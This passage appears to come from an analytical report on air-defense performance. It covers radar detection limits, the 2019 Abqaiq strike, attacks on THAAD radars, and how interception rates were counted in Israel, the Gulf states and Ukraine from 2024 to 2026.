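These distances are upper limits, since hills and buildings block the view and a radar may be too weak to detect a small object at that range. Other things being equal, detection range varies with the fourth root of the strength of a target's echo, so a drone that reflects a hundredth as much as a fighter shows up at about a third of the distance. Many radars also filter out slow objects so that birds and road traffic don't fill the screen, and a propeller drone can be slow enough that the radar filters it out too.

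This is why a defender may see even a slow drone late. If a radar on a mast can't pick out a Shahed until it is 15 km away, the crew has five minutes instead of the eighteen that the horizon alone would allow.

### Abqaiq, 2019

On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the oil-processing plant at Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia and the oil field at Khurais. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Saudi Arabia counted 18 drones, all of which hit Abqaiq, and seven cruise missiles. CSIS reports that four of the cruise missiles fell short of Khurais, while Middle East Forum's *Are Air Defense Systems Ready to Confront Drone Swarms?* reports that four hit it. U.S. and Saudi officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

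*Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?*, an online analysis, lists six launchers for Shahine short-range missiles, several anti-aircraft guns and a Patriot battery at Abqaiq. The attack came from the north. CSIS judged from overhead imagery that the Patriots were facing south, toward Yemen, where Houthi forces had fired hundreds of missiles at the kingdom. *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia's Air Defenses* (Knights and Hiney, 2019) says that most of the defenses in the area faced east. A Patriot radar covers an arc of only 120 degrees, so a battery facing either south or east would not have covered the north.

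The weapons also flew low. Knights and Hiney put the time from detection to impact at two to three minutes. The guns and Shahines dated from a time when the targets were aircraft. Firing them near a working oil plant, or at something that might be a civilian aircraft, was also risky.

In the capacity example, a battery facing the right way would have had about one shot for each drone that hit Abqaiq, so a shortage of shots hardly explains why the defense failed. In the leakage formula, P, the chance of finding and tracking a weapon, was close to zero. CSIS concluded that the interceptors were not the main problem, and so did Knights and Hiney.

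Some of the missing measures would have cost very little. Saudi crews didn't have Kuwait's air picture, which might have given them earlier warning, and didn't act on local reports and social media posts hinting that something was coming. More experienced crews on the Yemen front had learned to use human spotters to point a radar at the right patch of sky, where a narrow beam can pick up small targets. The northern crews lacked that training, even though two drones launched from Iraq had hit Saudi oil pumping stations that May.

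Two months later, Saudi Arabia was rearranging its defenses to cover every direction, an industry source told Defense News for *How can Saudi Arabia secure its airspace?* (2019). The U.S. Army was already developing a 360-degree radar for the Patriot and hoped to field the first in 2022. *Next-gen air defense radar approved for low-rate production* (Judson, 2025) reported that the Army did not approve the radar for low-rate production until April 2025.

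### Mixed raids, decoys and cluster warheads

Mixed raids put different weapons in the air together. ORF Middle East argues that slow drones clutter the radar picture and can draw interceptors away from the ballistic missiles behind them. One Patriot radar may have to handle both drones and missiles. When a crew uses a channel on a drone, it can't use that channel on a missile for the next 45 seconds, which is a reason to leave drones to guns, helicopters and interceptor drones even when Patriot interceptors are plentiful.

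Decoys have a similar effect. Suppose that 18 armed drones arrive with 18 unarmed ones and the crew can't tell them apart. The crew fires half of its 18 shots at decoys, and the average number of armed drones that get through rises from 3.6 to 10.8. If better sensors let the crew recognize and ignore two thirds of the decoys, that average falls to 7.2. A camera or radar that can identify decoys can therefore help the defender as much as several more guidance channels.

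Cluster warheads shorten the time in which an interception is useful. The Iranian version releases 24 to 80 bomblets at high altitude and scatters them over several miles, according to Cicurel. An interceptor has to hit the missile before the release, because afterwards there are dozens of small falling objects, and even a successful hit at low altitude may scatter them. A lower layer of defense is then little use as a second try, so the leakage rate for these missiles is closer to the upper layer's rate alone than to the product of the two layers' rates.

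Few systems can make such an interception outside the atmosphere. Cicurel writes that only Israel's Arrow 3 and the U.S. Navy's SM-3 can. That list may be too short, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026) describes THAAD as working both inside and outside the atmosphere.

Israel's military assessed that more than half of the missiles Iran fired at it in the war's first weeks carried cluster warheads, compared with three known cases in June 2025. In the first two weeks, 3 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. Cicurel reports that the figure was about 27 percent from March 13 to 22, although Iran was by then firing far fewer missiles at a time, so leakage can rise even as raids get smaller. Part of the increase came from Israel's decision to let some bomblets fall to save interceptors. The 27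 percent also combines bomblets with full-size warheads, which do much more damage. Bomblets cannot penetrate hardened shelters, but they can damage equipment in the open.

### Attacks on the radars

A THAAD battery has six launchers, 48 interceptors and one radar, the AN/TPY-2. The interceptors are useless without data from that radar or another one. The radar sits on trailers, but its crew can't move it quickly or wall it in, because it has to send and receive signals. Manufacturers had built only 16 for all customers by March 2026, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, and replacing one takes years.

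The best-established loss is the radar at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. A CNN report on the website of Oregon television station KTVZ described a satellite image of the damage. It showed two craters beside the radar, and all five of the radar's trailers appeared destroyed or badly damaged. The strike probably came on March 1 or 2. NDTV reported that a U.S. official later confirmed that Iran had destroyed the radar.

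The evidence from the United Arab Emirates is less complete. Iran hit buildings that housed the same type of radar at two sites, but in early March CNN couldn't tell whether the equipment inside was damaged, according to its report on ABC 17 News. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reported that images released in April by Iran's Press TV seemed to show burn marks on the radar at one of the sites, al-Ruwais. In May, *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post analysis reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, listed damaged or destroyed THAAD radars and equipment in Jordan and at both Emirati sites. The Post relied mostly on images released by Iranian media, but it checked them against European and commercial satellite pictures and found none that Iran had altered. It seems safe to say that Iran destroyed one THAAD radar and damaged THAAD equipment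 at two more sites, but it is still uncertain whether it put both Emirati radars out of action.

TWZ cites an image of a charred tent in Saudi Arabia that had earlier sheltered a THAAD radar, but the image doesn't establish that the radar was inside when the tent burned. Iran also damaged at least one of the three faces of a different type of radar, a large fixed early-warning radar in Qatar. In July Iran's armed forces said they had destroyed another THAAD radar and a Patriot system in Jordan. This is only a claim, which Sputnik's *Iranian Army Says Destroyed THAAD Radar, Patriot System at US Base* (2026) relayed from Iran's state broadcaster.

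Losing the upper layer can greatly weaken a defense. In the earlier 50-weapon example, the chance of stopping everything falls from 92 percent with two layers to 13 percent with one. The effect was less drastic in March 2026, when defenders kept intercepting over 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones overall, by Cicurel's count. Other radars and ships covered some of the gaps. But Iran's daily ballistic missile launches also fell by more than 90 percent within two weeks, so the damaged network never faced another attack as large as the first day's.

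### Earlier warning and an outer layer

The most direct way to detect low-flying weapons sooner is to put the radar higher. After Abqaiq, CSIS argued that a U.S. Army balloon program, which Congress had defunded after a mishap in testing, could have spotted such an attack from hundreds of miles away. By the horizon formula, a radar at 10,000 feet could detect a missile flying at 300 feet from about 165 miles away. Even that shorter range would have increased the warning time from two minutes to nineteen.

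Keeping a radar airborne all the time is expensive because, as CBO's figures imply, it takes four aircraft for every one kept in the air. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* puts the cheapest nationwide systems it studied at $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years, and warns that even with them, many missiles launched at one place could overwhelm the defenses there. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's missile defense project, told Breaking Defense that defending fewer sites more heavily was more realistic.

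In March 2026 the U.S. Navy was sending at least five E-2D radar planes toward the Middle East, and Australia sent an E-7A to the Emirates. Cicurel favors such aircraft because they can move and can see from above the drones that ground radars miss. But they are safer than a fixed radar only while flying or well protected on the ground. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Iran destroyed a U.S. E-3 radar plane at a Saudi base after crews repeatedly parked it in the same unprotected spot.

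Sharing radar tracks between countries is cheaper, since the radars already exist. In January 2026 the United States opened a joint air defense cell with its Gulf partners at Al Udeid in Qatar and placed officers in their command centers. Cicurel wants to go further and have the country with the best shot take it, regardless of which country the weapon is heading for. A neighbor with unused guidance channels could then help a battery that has run out of its own.

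The technical links between defense systems need testing too. In February 2020, a software error caused two Patriot interceptors to miss a target in a U.S. test that used tracking data from a THAAD radar. The same kind of test succeeded that October, according to CSIS.

Fighters can reduce a raid before it reaches the batteries. In 2026, U.S. and partner aircraft patrolled the Gulf and shot down drones and cruise missiles that ground batteries are less suited to stop at long range and low altitude. If fighters destroy half of a 36-weapon raid, the battery in the example faces 18 weapons, and the average number of leakers drops from 21.6 to 3.6. Each weapon the fighters stop means one fewer leaker, because the battery would have had no shot left for it. But the fighters have to be in the air when the raid comes, and battery crews have to know which tracks are friendly. The three F-15Es over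 Kuwait were flying near major bases and the zones where Kuwaiti batteries were engaging targets.

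## Interception rates in Israel and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

Each government decides for itself what to count in the numerator and denominator of its interception rate. For the missiles Iran fired at Israel in June 2025, rates from 35 to 94 percent can be calculated from the published numbers.

### What goes into the rate

The widest count includes every weapon launched, even those that never arrive. In October 2024 Iran launched about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, but Israel's military counted 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* attributes the difference to missiles that failed during launch, and videos filmed in Iran support a failure rate of about 10 percent. A government that counts those missiles as stopped credits its air defenses for failures caused by poor Iranian workmanship.

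A narrower count leaves out weapons that the defender chose to ignore. Crews often hold their fire if they expect a missile to fall in the sea or on open ground. This saves interceptors, but outsiders can't easily tell a missile that a crew let through from one that it tried to hit and missed. After Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, President Trump said the defenders had shot down 13 and let the last one go because it threatened nothing. *Burn Rate*, an earlier JINSA study (Cicurel, 2025), reports that this missile damaged a communications dome worth $15 million.

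A successful interception can also do damage. On April 8, 2026, Emirati defenses shot down a weapon, which official statistics count as a success, but the debris set fires at the Habshan gas complex in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the fires injured three people and that the complex suspended operations.

The twelve-day war of June 2025 shows how much these choices can change the result. Israel's military said that it had intercepted 86 percent of Iran's missiles and that 36 had hit populated areas. JINSA counted 574 missiles fired and 57 hits on populated areas, using news reports as well as the military's statements. If the 36 hits were the 14 percent that Israel failed to stop, it tried to stop about 258 missiles. Cicurel combines that number with JINSA's count of hits to estimate that the defenders stopped 201 missiles and let 316 fall without trying to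 intercept them.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that did not hit a populated area, by Israel's count | 538 of 574 | 94% |
| Missiles that did not hit a populated area, by JINSA's count | 517 of 574 | 90% |
| Missiles stopped out of those engaged, by Israel's count | 222 of 258 | 86% |
| Missiles stopped out of those engaged, with JINSA's count of hits | 201 of 258 | 78% |
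| Missiles stopped out of all those fired | 201 of 574 | 35% |

The lower figures are uncertain because the 258 depends on Israel's count of 36 hits being right. If there were 57 hits and the 86 percent was accurate, Israel engaged about 407 missiles, stopped 350 and let only 167 fall. The calculation also assumes that every missile the defenders missed hit a populated area, so it leaves out any that hit a desert air base. Cicurel cites a Haaretz report that Iranian missiles directly hit five Israeli military bases during the war, so some of the missiles listed as allowed to fall may well have hit their targets.

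### Israel

Comparing the number of impacts with the number of missiles fired is safer. The table does this for Iran's attacks on Israel. The 2024 impact counts come from *Shallow Ramparts*, a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). The ranges for June 2025 cover both the study's figures and JINSA's. The 2026 shares are the JINSA figures given earlier, which include bomblets from cluster warheads but cover only populated areas.

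| Attack | Ballistic missiles fired | Impacts | Share that landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 120 | about 9 | 8% |
| October 2024 | 180 to 200 | 44 or 45 | 22 to 25% |
| June 2025 | 500 to 574 | 50 to 60 | 9 to 12% |
| First two weeks of the 2026 war | – | – | 3% |
| March 13–22, 2026 | – | – | 27% |

The official account of April 2024 was much more favorable. Shephard Media's *How the Israeli Defense Forces overcame Iran's attack* reported that Israel and its partners had stopped 99 percent of 330 drones and missiles, and that one ballistic missile had hit Nevatim air base. At 99 percent, about three would have gotten through. Nine impacts would lower the rate to 97 percent, and since all nine were ballistic missiles, the rate against those was about 92 percent. The roughly 200 drones and cruise missiles raised the overall rate because they were easier to stop over such a distance.

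In October Iran left out the slow weapons and fired a larger number of more reliable ballistic missiles in a coordinated attack, which gave Israel no time to reload its launchers. Most were aimed at Nevatim. FPRI counts 32 missiles that got through to the base, compared with four in April, and concludes that there were more missiles than the defenses there could engage. The count is consistent with saturation, but Israel may instead have let some missiles hit the base to save interceptors for its cities, and the craters can't show which explanation is right.

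The 32 missiles did little harm. One directly hit a hardened shelter for F-35 fighters, but the attack damaged no aircraft and only a handful of hangars. An air base spread over several square kilometers, with its aircraft in concrete shelters, can withstand dozens of hits. In June 2025 a smaller share of missiles got through, but they did much more damage. One strike on the Bazan oil refinery in Haifa killed three employees and damaged the power plant that supplied it with steam and electricity, which led the company to shut down the whole refinery. Another wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot.

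Israel's interceptors were only one reason that leakage was lower in June 2025 than in October 2024. Israeli aircraft also attacked launchers on the road and sealed the tunnels where Iran kept them, and Iran never managed a salvo as large as the one in October. FPRI thinks that the smaller, less organized salvos were easier to stop, and that the two THAAD batteries the United States had sent may also have helped. A country that can't attack the launchers should expect leakage closer to October's.

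Individual missiles that got through the defenses still did great harm in 2026. On March 1, one missile killed nine people in a residential area of Beit Shemesh. On March 21, Israeli forces tried several times to intercept two missiles with large warheads and failed. The missiles hit Arad and Dimona, the town nearest Israel's nuclear research center, injuring nearly 200 people. If the interception attempts had failed independently, failing to stop both would have been very unlikely for any given pair of missiles. A shared cause is plausible, but hundreds of missiles were fired over three weeks, so such a day could also have happened by chance.

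### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) drew an estimated 48 percent of everything Iran fired at the Arab states in the war's first two weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The country is about 60 miles from Iran at its closest point. Defense analyst David Des Roches told the outlet that Iran still had all its shorter-range missiles because they can't reach Israel and the June 2025 war had not depleted them.

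At first the UAE also published the most useful numbers of any Gulf state. The table gives the defense ministry's running totals from February 28. The March 3 totals come from *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (Mills, 2026). The rest come from articles in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, including *UAE air defences intercept 6 ballistic missiles, 125 drones* (2026), printed on March 5, and *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026), printed on March 10.

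| Total up to | Ballistic missiles detected | Destroyed | Fell in the sea | Landed in the country | Drones detected | Fell in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 186 | 172 | 13 | 1 | 812 | 57 (7.0%) |
| March 5 | 196 | 181 | 13 | 2 | 1,072 | 71 (6.6%) |
| March 10 | 262 | 241 | 19 | 2 | 1,475 | 90 (6.1%) |
| April 8 | 537 "engaged" | – | – | – | 2,256 "engaged" | – |

The Emirati interception rate depends on whether crews tried to stop the 19 missiles that fell in the sea. The rate was 99 percent if they tracked those missiles and let them go, and 92 percent if they fired and missed. Either way, less than 1 percent of the missiles landed in the country. *Iran conflict 2026*, an article for the defense publisher Janes (Binnie, 2026), makes the same point about the first day, when the ministry reported 132 missiles destroyed and five in the sea. The rate that day was an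 unprecedented 100 percent if nobody had shot at the five.

Drones got through about eight times as often, by the ministry's count. The 6.1 percent is probably slightly higher than the share of drones that came down on land. Binnie had reported that some of the 14 drones that got through on the first day fell into the sea, but the later totals list every drone that wasn't intercepted as having fallen inside the country. The figures also don't separate drones that hit a building from drones that crashed in the desert.

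The ministry gave its last full breakdown on March 10. (CSIS dates the change to March 9, but Aletihad's figures for the 10th still include the leakers.) After that, the ministry wrote "engaged" instead of "detected" and stopped reporting outcomes. It didn't respond when Breaking Defense asked why. Analyst Brian Carter suggested that publishing interceptions helped Iran work out how many interceptors the UAE had left. Another analyst, Jean Loup Samaan, guessed that Gulf defenses were running low.

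The figures were also unusually bad on March 10, the last day of the published breakdown. That day 9 of 35 drones got through, or 26 percent, compared with 10 of 368, or about 3 percent, over the previous four days. One day with 35 drones is too small a sample to establish a trend, and the breakdown may have ended then by coincidence. But the defenses may also have been getting worse, and the public no longer had the figures to check.

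Many later accounts treat the "engaged" totals as interceptions. In a Tel Aviv University paper, *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, Fainberg and Fadlon (2026) write that the UAE intercepted 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones by the April 8 ceasefire, at rates above 95 percent for both. The ministry said only that it had engaged them (Aletihad, 2026). Its running total continues the earlier count of detections, so it includes the missiles that fell in the sea. For drones, the ministry's last actual interception rate was 94 percent, slightly below the paper's figure. If that rate held until the ceasefire, about 140 drones fell in the country. If the March 10 rate had become normal, the number would be about 290.

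### Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia

In the first days, through March 3, Qatar's overall interception rate was 87 percent, but the rate was much lower for drones than for ballistic missiles. Qatar intercepted 98 of 101 ballistic missiles (97 percent), all three cruise missiles, and 24 of 39 drones (62 percent). On March 2 a drone attack on the Ras Laffan industrial complex led QatarEnergy, the state energy company, to halt all its liquefied natural gas production. Two days later a ballistic missile hit Al Udeid.

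Interception rates cannbe calculated from the figures Kuwait and Bahrain published. In the first days Kuwait reported 178 ballistic missiles and 384 drones as "monitored and intercepted," and it did not report detections and interceptions separately until March 6. Bahrain announced that it had destroyed 73 missiles and 91 drones by March 3 but did not say how many had arrived. Iranian weapons had meanwhile hit a residential tower in Manama and the headquarters of the U.S. Fifth Fleet. The Pentagon put the cost of one strike on the headquarters at about $200 million.

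Saudi Arabia announced interceptions as they happened and often said where, so its figures can't be used to calculate an interception rate, but they are good evidence of what Iran was trying to hit. The targets included oil facilities in the Eastern Province, the Shaybah oil field near the Emirati border, and the Samref refinery on the Red Sea. On March 19 a Patriot battery that Greece had kept in the kingdom since 2021 shot down two missiles heading for oil infrastructure.

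Some Gulf states reported interception rates of 80 to 90 percent, according to CSIS, which compared them to Ukraine's best. CSIS noted that the United States had not verified the rates. It could not tell whether each country's total included weapons that American crews had shot down, but thought this likely because the rates were so high. If so, the figures measure a defense that includes U.S. batteries, ships and fighters, and a country buying the same equipment should not expect to match them alone.

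### Why drones produced most of the hits

By Cicurel's count, Iran had launched roughly 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles by late March in the 2026 war. The drones scored more than 180 hits and the missiles a little over 90, which are hit rates of about 5 and 6 percent. Across the whole region, drones hit more targets mainly because Iran launched more than twice as many of them, although Cicurel attributes the difference to drones evading interception more often.

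The drone's advantage is clearer in the Gulf. The UAE let through 6 percent of drones and under 1 percent of missiles, and Qatar's early record shows an even larger advantage for drones. The regional average probably hides this because it includes Israel, where ballistic missiles did most of the damage. Drones take hours to reach Israel and cross other countries on the way, while those flying to the UAE cross only the Gulf. In June 2025 Arab and European partners helped shoot down some of those bound for Israel, although JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) calls their help limited.

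Samaan told Breaking Defense that most systems in the Gulf are designed to stop missiles and rockets. Andreas Krieg of King's College London said the loss of early-warning radars made it easier for some drones to get through. He also thought the Gulf states were saving their ground-launched interceptors for ballistic missiles and leaving drones to fighter jets. Some Iranian drones now have jet engines, which leave defenders less time to react, and others receive commands through a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect.

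Drones were also harder to stop before launch. A ballistic missile needs a large launch vehicle, a trained crew and preparations that aircraft can spot. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms and takes off from a rail on a pickup truck, which then drives away. Cicurel argues that this is why strikes on launchers reduced Iran's missile fire but not its drone fire. Over the first ten days of the war, Iran sent about six drones a day at Saudi Arabia. From March 10 to 16 it sent about 29 a day, mostly at oil fields and export facilities. If Saudi defenses let through 6 percent of drones, as the UAE's did, hits would have risen from two or three a week to about twelve with no change in the interception rate.

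### Did the defenses hold?

Cicurel thinks the defenses succeeded on the whole. U.S., Israeli and Arab forces intercepted over 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones, and important military sites kept working. Fainberg and Fadlon similarly find that infrastructure and finance in the UAE kept operating with little disruption. Both accounts have weaknesses. JINSA had campaigned since 2018 for the regional arrangements that Cicurel credits with the success, and Fainberg and Fadlon acknowledge that censorship makes the Emirati figures hard to verify.

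A comparison with ships suggests that the defenses still made a very large difference. Of 26 projectiles known to have been fired at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, where ships had little protection, 14 hit, or 54 percent. Over the whole war up to late March, about 270 of some 5,400 weapons hit, or 5 percent. Ships and buildings are different kinds of target, and 26 is a small sample, but these caveats do not easily explain a tenfold difference.

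The other reading is that the few weapons that got through were enough to do serious damage. The Soufan Center's *Iran's Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) found that Iran's attacks on its neighbors had caused significant physical and economic damage by early April. Iranian weapons struck refineries, fuel stores, ports, power stations, Amazon data centers and an offshore drilling rig. The damaged sites included the large Saudi refinery at Ras Tanura. Operators shut plants down and missed export schedules even where the damage was slight. Brent crude repeatedly rose above $100 a barrel, a price it had not reached since 2022.

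Leakers caused only part of that, though. The Soufan Center judges that closing the Strait of Hormuz did more for Iran than its missile and drone strikes. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, and shippers stopped using it because of attacks on vessels that no Patriot battery covered. Qatar's gas also leaves through Hormuz, so Ras Laffan might soon have had to stop production even if every drone had missed.

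The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The defenses kept cities and bases working under an attack that would otherwise have overwhelmed them. They did much less to keep oil and gas flowing, because one drone can close a plant, and even a safe plant needs a way to export. A national interception rate covers only the protection of cities and bases.

### After the ceasefire

The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council said the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones by June 10 (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). The UAE accounts for about 40 percent of that total if the weapons it "engaged" count as interceptions.

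The defenses did worse when full-scale fighting resumed in July. In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), a U.S. official said Iran attacked at least nine U.S. outposts between July 9 and late July and caused "significant" damage at several. On July 17 and 18, drones and ballistic missiles killed three U.S. soldiers at Muwaffaq Salti in Jordan, the base where Iran had destroyed a THAAD radar in March. The official said Iran had overwhelmed the defenses with a mix of drones and advanced missiles, some of which can steer on the way down.

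The same official said that U.S. forces, short of interceptors, were letting some weapons through when they judged that no American lives were at risk. NBC News had reported this a few days earlier. The official was anonymous, and U.S. Central Command refused to discuss how many strikes there had been. The practice makes the July interception rates hard to interpret, because a weapon that lands may have beaten the defense, or the crew may have chosen not to fire a Patriot to protect an empty building. A policy of protecting people first would also leave unmanned or lightly staffed infrastructure among the first things undefended.

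The attacks since then have been smaller, and the public evidence about them is poorer. Lacsina's *Middle East War* reports that in mid-November the United States denied an Iranian claim to have hit a radar in Bahrain. Two days later, Iran said it had sent six drones at a U.S. air-defense radar, while Bahrain reported interceptions (The Irish Times, *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base*, 2026). Neither side gave outsiders a way to check its claims. On November 18, Bahrain announced its third interception of Iranian attacks that week, and Iran attacked Kuwait for the first time since September, targeting U.S. drone and missile installations at the Ali Al Salem base. Alashray (2026), in *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, also reported that the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen had destroyed a Houthi cruise missile heading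 for Riyadh.

Saudi Arabia and the Houthis have since been exchanging fire almost daily, and Houthi weapons have hit oil infrastructure, airports and towers in Riyadh's financial district. *Live updates* (Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina, 2026) reported that Saudi defenses intercepted a missile aimed at the capital on December 4. On December 5 the Houthis publicly threatened Al Faisaliah Tower, an office building in the center of the city. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) reported that a projectile hit the tower the next day. Nobody was hurt, according to the first official estimates. The defenders failed to stop the projectile even though they had a day's notice of the target and had been protecting the capital for months.

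## Power plants and refineries under repeated attack in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has been defending its power system since October 2022, and Russia has been defending its refineries since early 2024. Both have been under attack much longer than any site in the Gulf. Small weekly risks add up over that time. A power station with a 98 percent chance of avoiding a hit in any one week has only a 35 percent chance of avoiding one for a year (0.98^52 = 0.35). The attacker also has time to learn which weapons get through and build more of them.

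### Drones over Ukraine

The Ukrainian Air Force reports every day how many drones Russia launched and how many Ukraine's defenses stopped, including those that jamming sent off course. Outside analysts add up these daily figures, so their monthly totals are only as reliable as the Air Force's counts.

The table's leaker counts for October 2025 and for April and May 2026 come from Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a newsletter the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Germany helps publish. The launch figures for December 2025 come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), written for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. The 2025 interception rates come from Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%”*. The late 2026 figures come from the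 Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* and analyst Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

| Month | Long-range drones launched | Share stopped | Drones that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | 98% | – |
| October 2025 | about 5,400 | 80% | 1,077 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | about 975 |
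| April 2026 | about 6,600 | 89% | 722 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 |
| October 2026, without decoys | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 |
| November 2026, night attacks only | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 |

From October 2025 to May 2026, launches rose about 39 percent, but the number of drones that got through fell 41 percent. Welsch credits better coordination and the growing use of interceptor drones. The number of places hit fell further, from 979 to 458, because more of the drones that got past the defenses missed their targets.

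Large raids did not get a larger share of their weapons through than small ones. On June 2, 2026, when Russia sent 73 missiles along with its drones, the defenders stopped 92 percent of the drones and 96 percent of the most common type of cruise missile. This may be consistent with the earlier arithmetic of saturation, in which a battery lets through everything beyond its capacity. When several hundred drones are spread over a whole night and a country as large as Ukraine, no more than a few dozen may ever be within reach of any one unit at a time.

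Russia responded by fitting jet engines to its drones. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report that it launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and they blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to see the change coming. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* puts the August number at about 2,800. These drones fly at around 400 km/h, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). A crew that detects an ordinary Shahed 15 km away has five minutes before it arrives, but just over two if the drone has a jet engine.

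In October the defenders stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds and 66 percent of jet-powered ones. Those rates and the month's totals imply that about 3,900 of the 6,473 drones had jet engines. If all 6,473 had been ordinary Shaheds, about 710 would have gotten through, less than half of the 1,614 that did.

Decoys make the rates harder to compare. Russia mixes cheap unarmed drones into its raids, and most tallies count downed decoys as successes. The October figure leaves decoys out. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) puts the number stopped at 7,143 with decoys included. Even if the defenders stopped every decoy, counting them would raise the October rate only from 75 to 82 percent, so the decline since May is real. For December 2025, Anokhin classes only 3,065 of the 5,131 drones as strike drones. If every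 drone that got through that month was armed, 32 percent of armed drones got through, compared with 19 percent of all drones.

### How a better defense can let more drones through

The number of leakers falls only if the leakage rate shrinks by a larger factor than launches grow.

In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones at Ukraine and 19 percent got through, or about 975. In November 2026, it launched 6,421 and 17.7 percent got through, or 1,137. Launches grew by 25 percent while the share getting through fell by only 7 percent, so the number getting through rose by 17 percent. If the same proportion of those drones hit something in both months, hits also rose by 17 percent. To hold the number at 975, the defenders would have needed to cut the share getting through to 15.2 percent.

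The comparison is rough because the December rate is rounded and the November data omit daytime attacks, so more weapons probably got through the defenses that November than the data show.

The better a defense already is, the larger the share of remaining leaks each additional percentage point of interception prevents. Welsch notes that at May's launch rate, one point was worth about 75 drones a month. That is a twentieth of the drones that get past a defense that lets through 20 percent, and about an eighth if it lets through 8.5 percent. Ukraine's defense ministry has set an interception target of 95 percent, which would have cut the number of drones that got through in May from 634 to 375.

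National figures also hide large differences between regions. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* compared damage reports by province from 2023 to early 2026 and found damage concentrated near the front, in the south, in big cities, and in places with industry, energy facilities or ports. The owner of a substation in Kharkiv should therefore plan for much worse damage than the national average.

### Ballistic missiles and the power stations

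Ukraine stops a far smaller share of ballistic missiles than of drones. Welsch reports that in May 2026 it stopped 26 percent of the 92 ballistic missiles Russia fired, up from 17 percent in April, and 78 percent of the 120 cruise missiles. The United Arab Emirates reported far better results against Iran's ballistic missiles, with less than 1 percent landing in the country.

Differences in coverage probably explain much of the gap, because the Ukrainian rate includes every missile, even those aimed at places no Patriot battery can reach. The Gulf states are much smaller and had U.S. help. Ukraine's supply of Patriot interceptors was also shrinking in 2026, after the war with Iran used up a large part of the world's stock.

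Ballistic missiles were 1.2 percent of the weapons Russia launched in May, but they delivered about half of the explosive that got through Ukraine's defenses. About 68 ballistic missiles got through, compared with 634 drones. Each missile carries a warhead of 400 to 500 kg, so together they delivered roughly 27 to 34 tonnes. Welsch estimates that all the weapons that got through that month carried 60 tonnes.

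Ukraine intercepted eight Iskander-M ballistic missiles or their North Korean equivalents in September 2026 and 11 in October, according to its Ministry of Defence. The ministry did not say how many Russia fired. If Russia launched 60 to 70 ballistic missiles in October, the number it builds in a typical month, Ukraine intercepted 16 to 18 percent of them.

Missiles have damaged power stations more than any other weapon has. On April 11, 2024, Russia destroyed the Trypilska thermal plant, the largest near Kyiv. President Volodymyr Zelensky said afterward that Russia had fired 11 missiles at it and that the defenders had shot down the first seven (64 percent) before running out of interceptors, so the other four destroyed the plant. That June he said that Russian strikes had knocked out 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. Russia was then launching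 only a few hundred long-range drones a month, so the number of weapons launched is a poor guide to how much electricity a country will lose.

The day after the attack on Trypilska, LB.ua (2024) reported that Oleksandr Kubrakov, the deputy prime minister then in charge of protecting infrastructure, said only air defense could protect large generating plants. Concrete could help protect transformers, and his ministry was already putting it around them.

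### Russian refineries

Russia publishes the number of drones it shoots down but not the number it fails to stop, so its figures give no leakage rate. According to *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, the defense ministry reported 19,000 Ukrainian drones shot down in October 2026 and 15,800 in November. The total for the year was over 122,000, across 54 regions and three seas. The daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 by November. Outsiders can't check these numbers.

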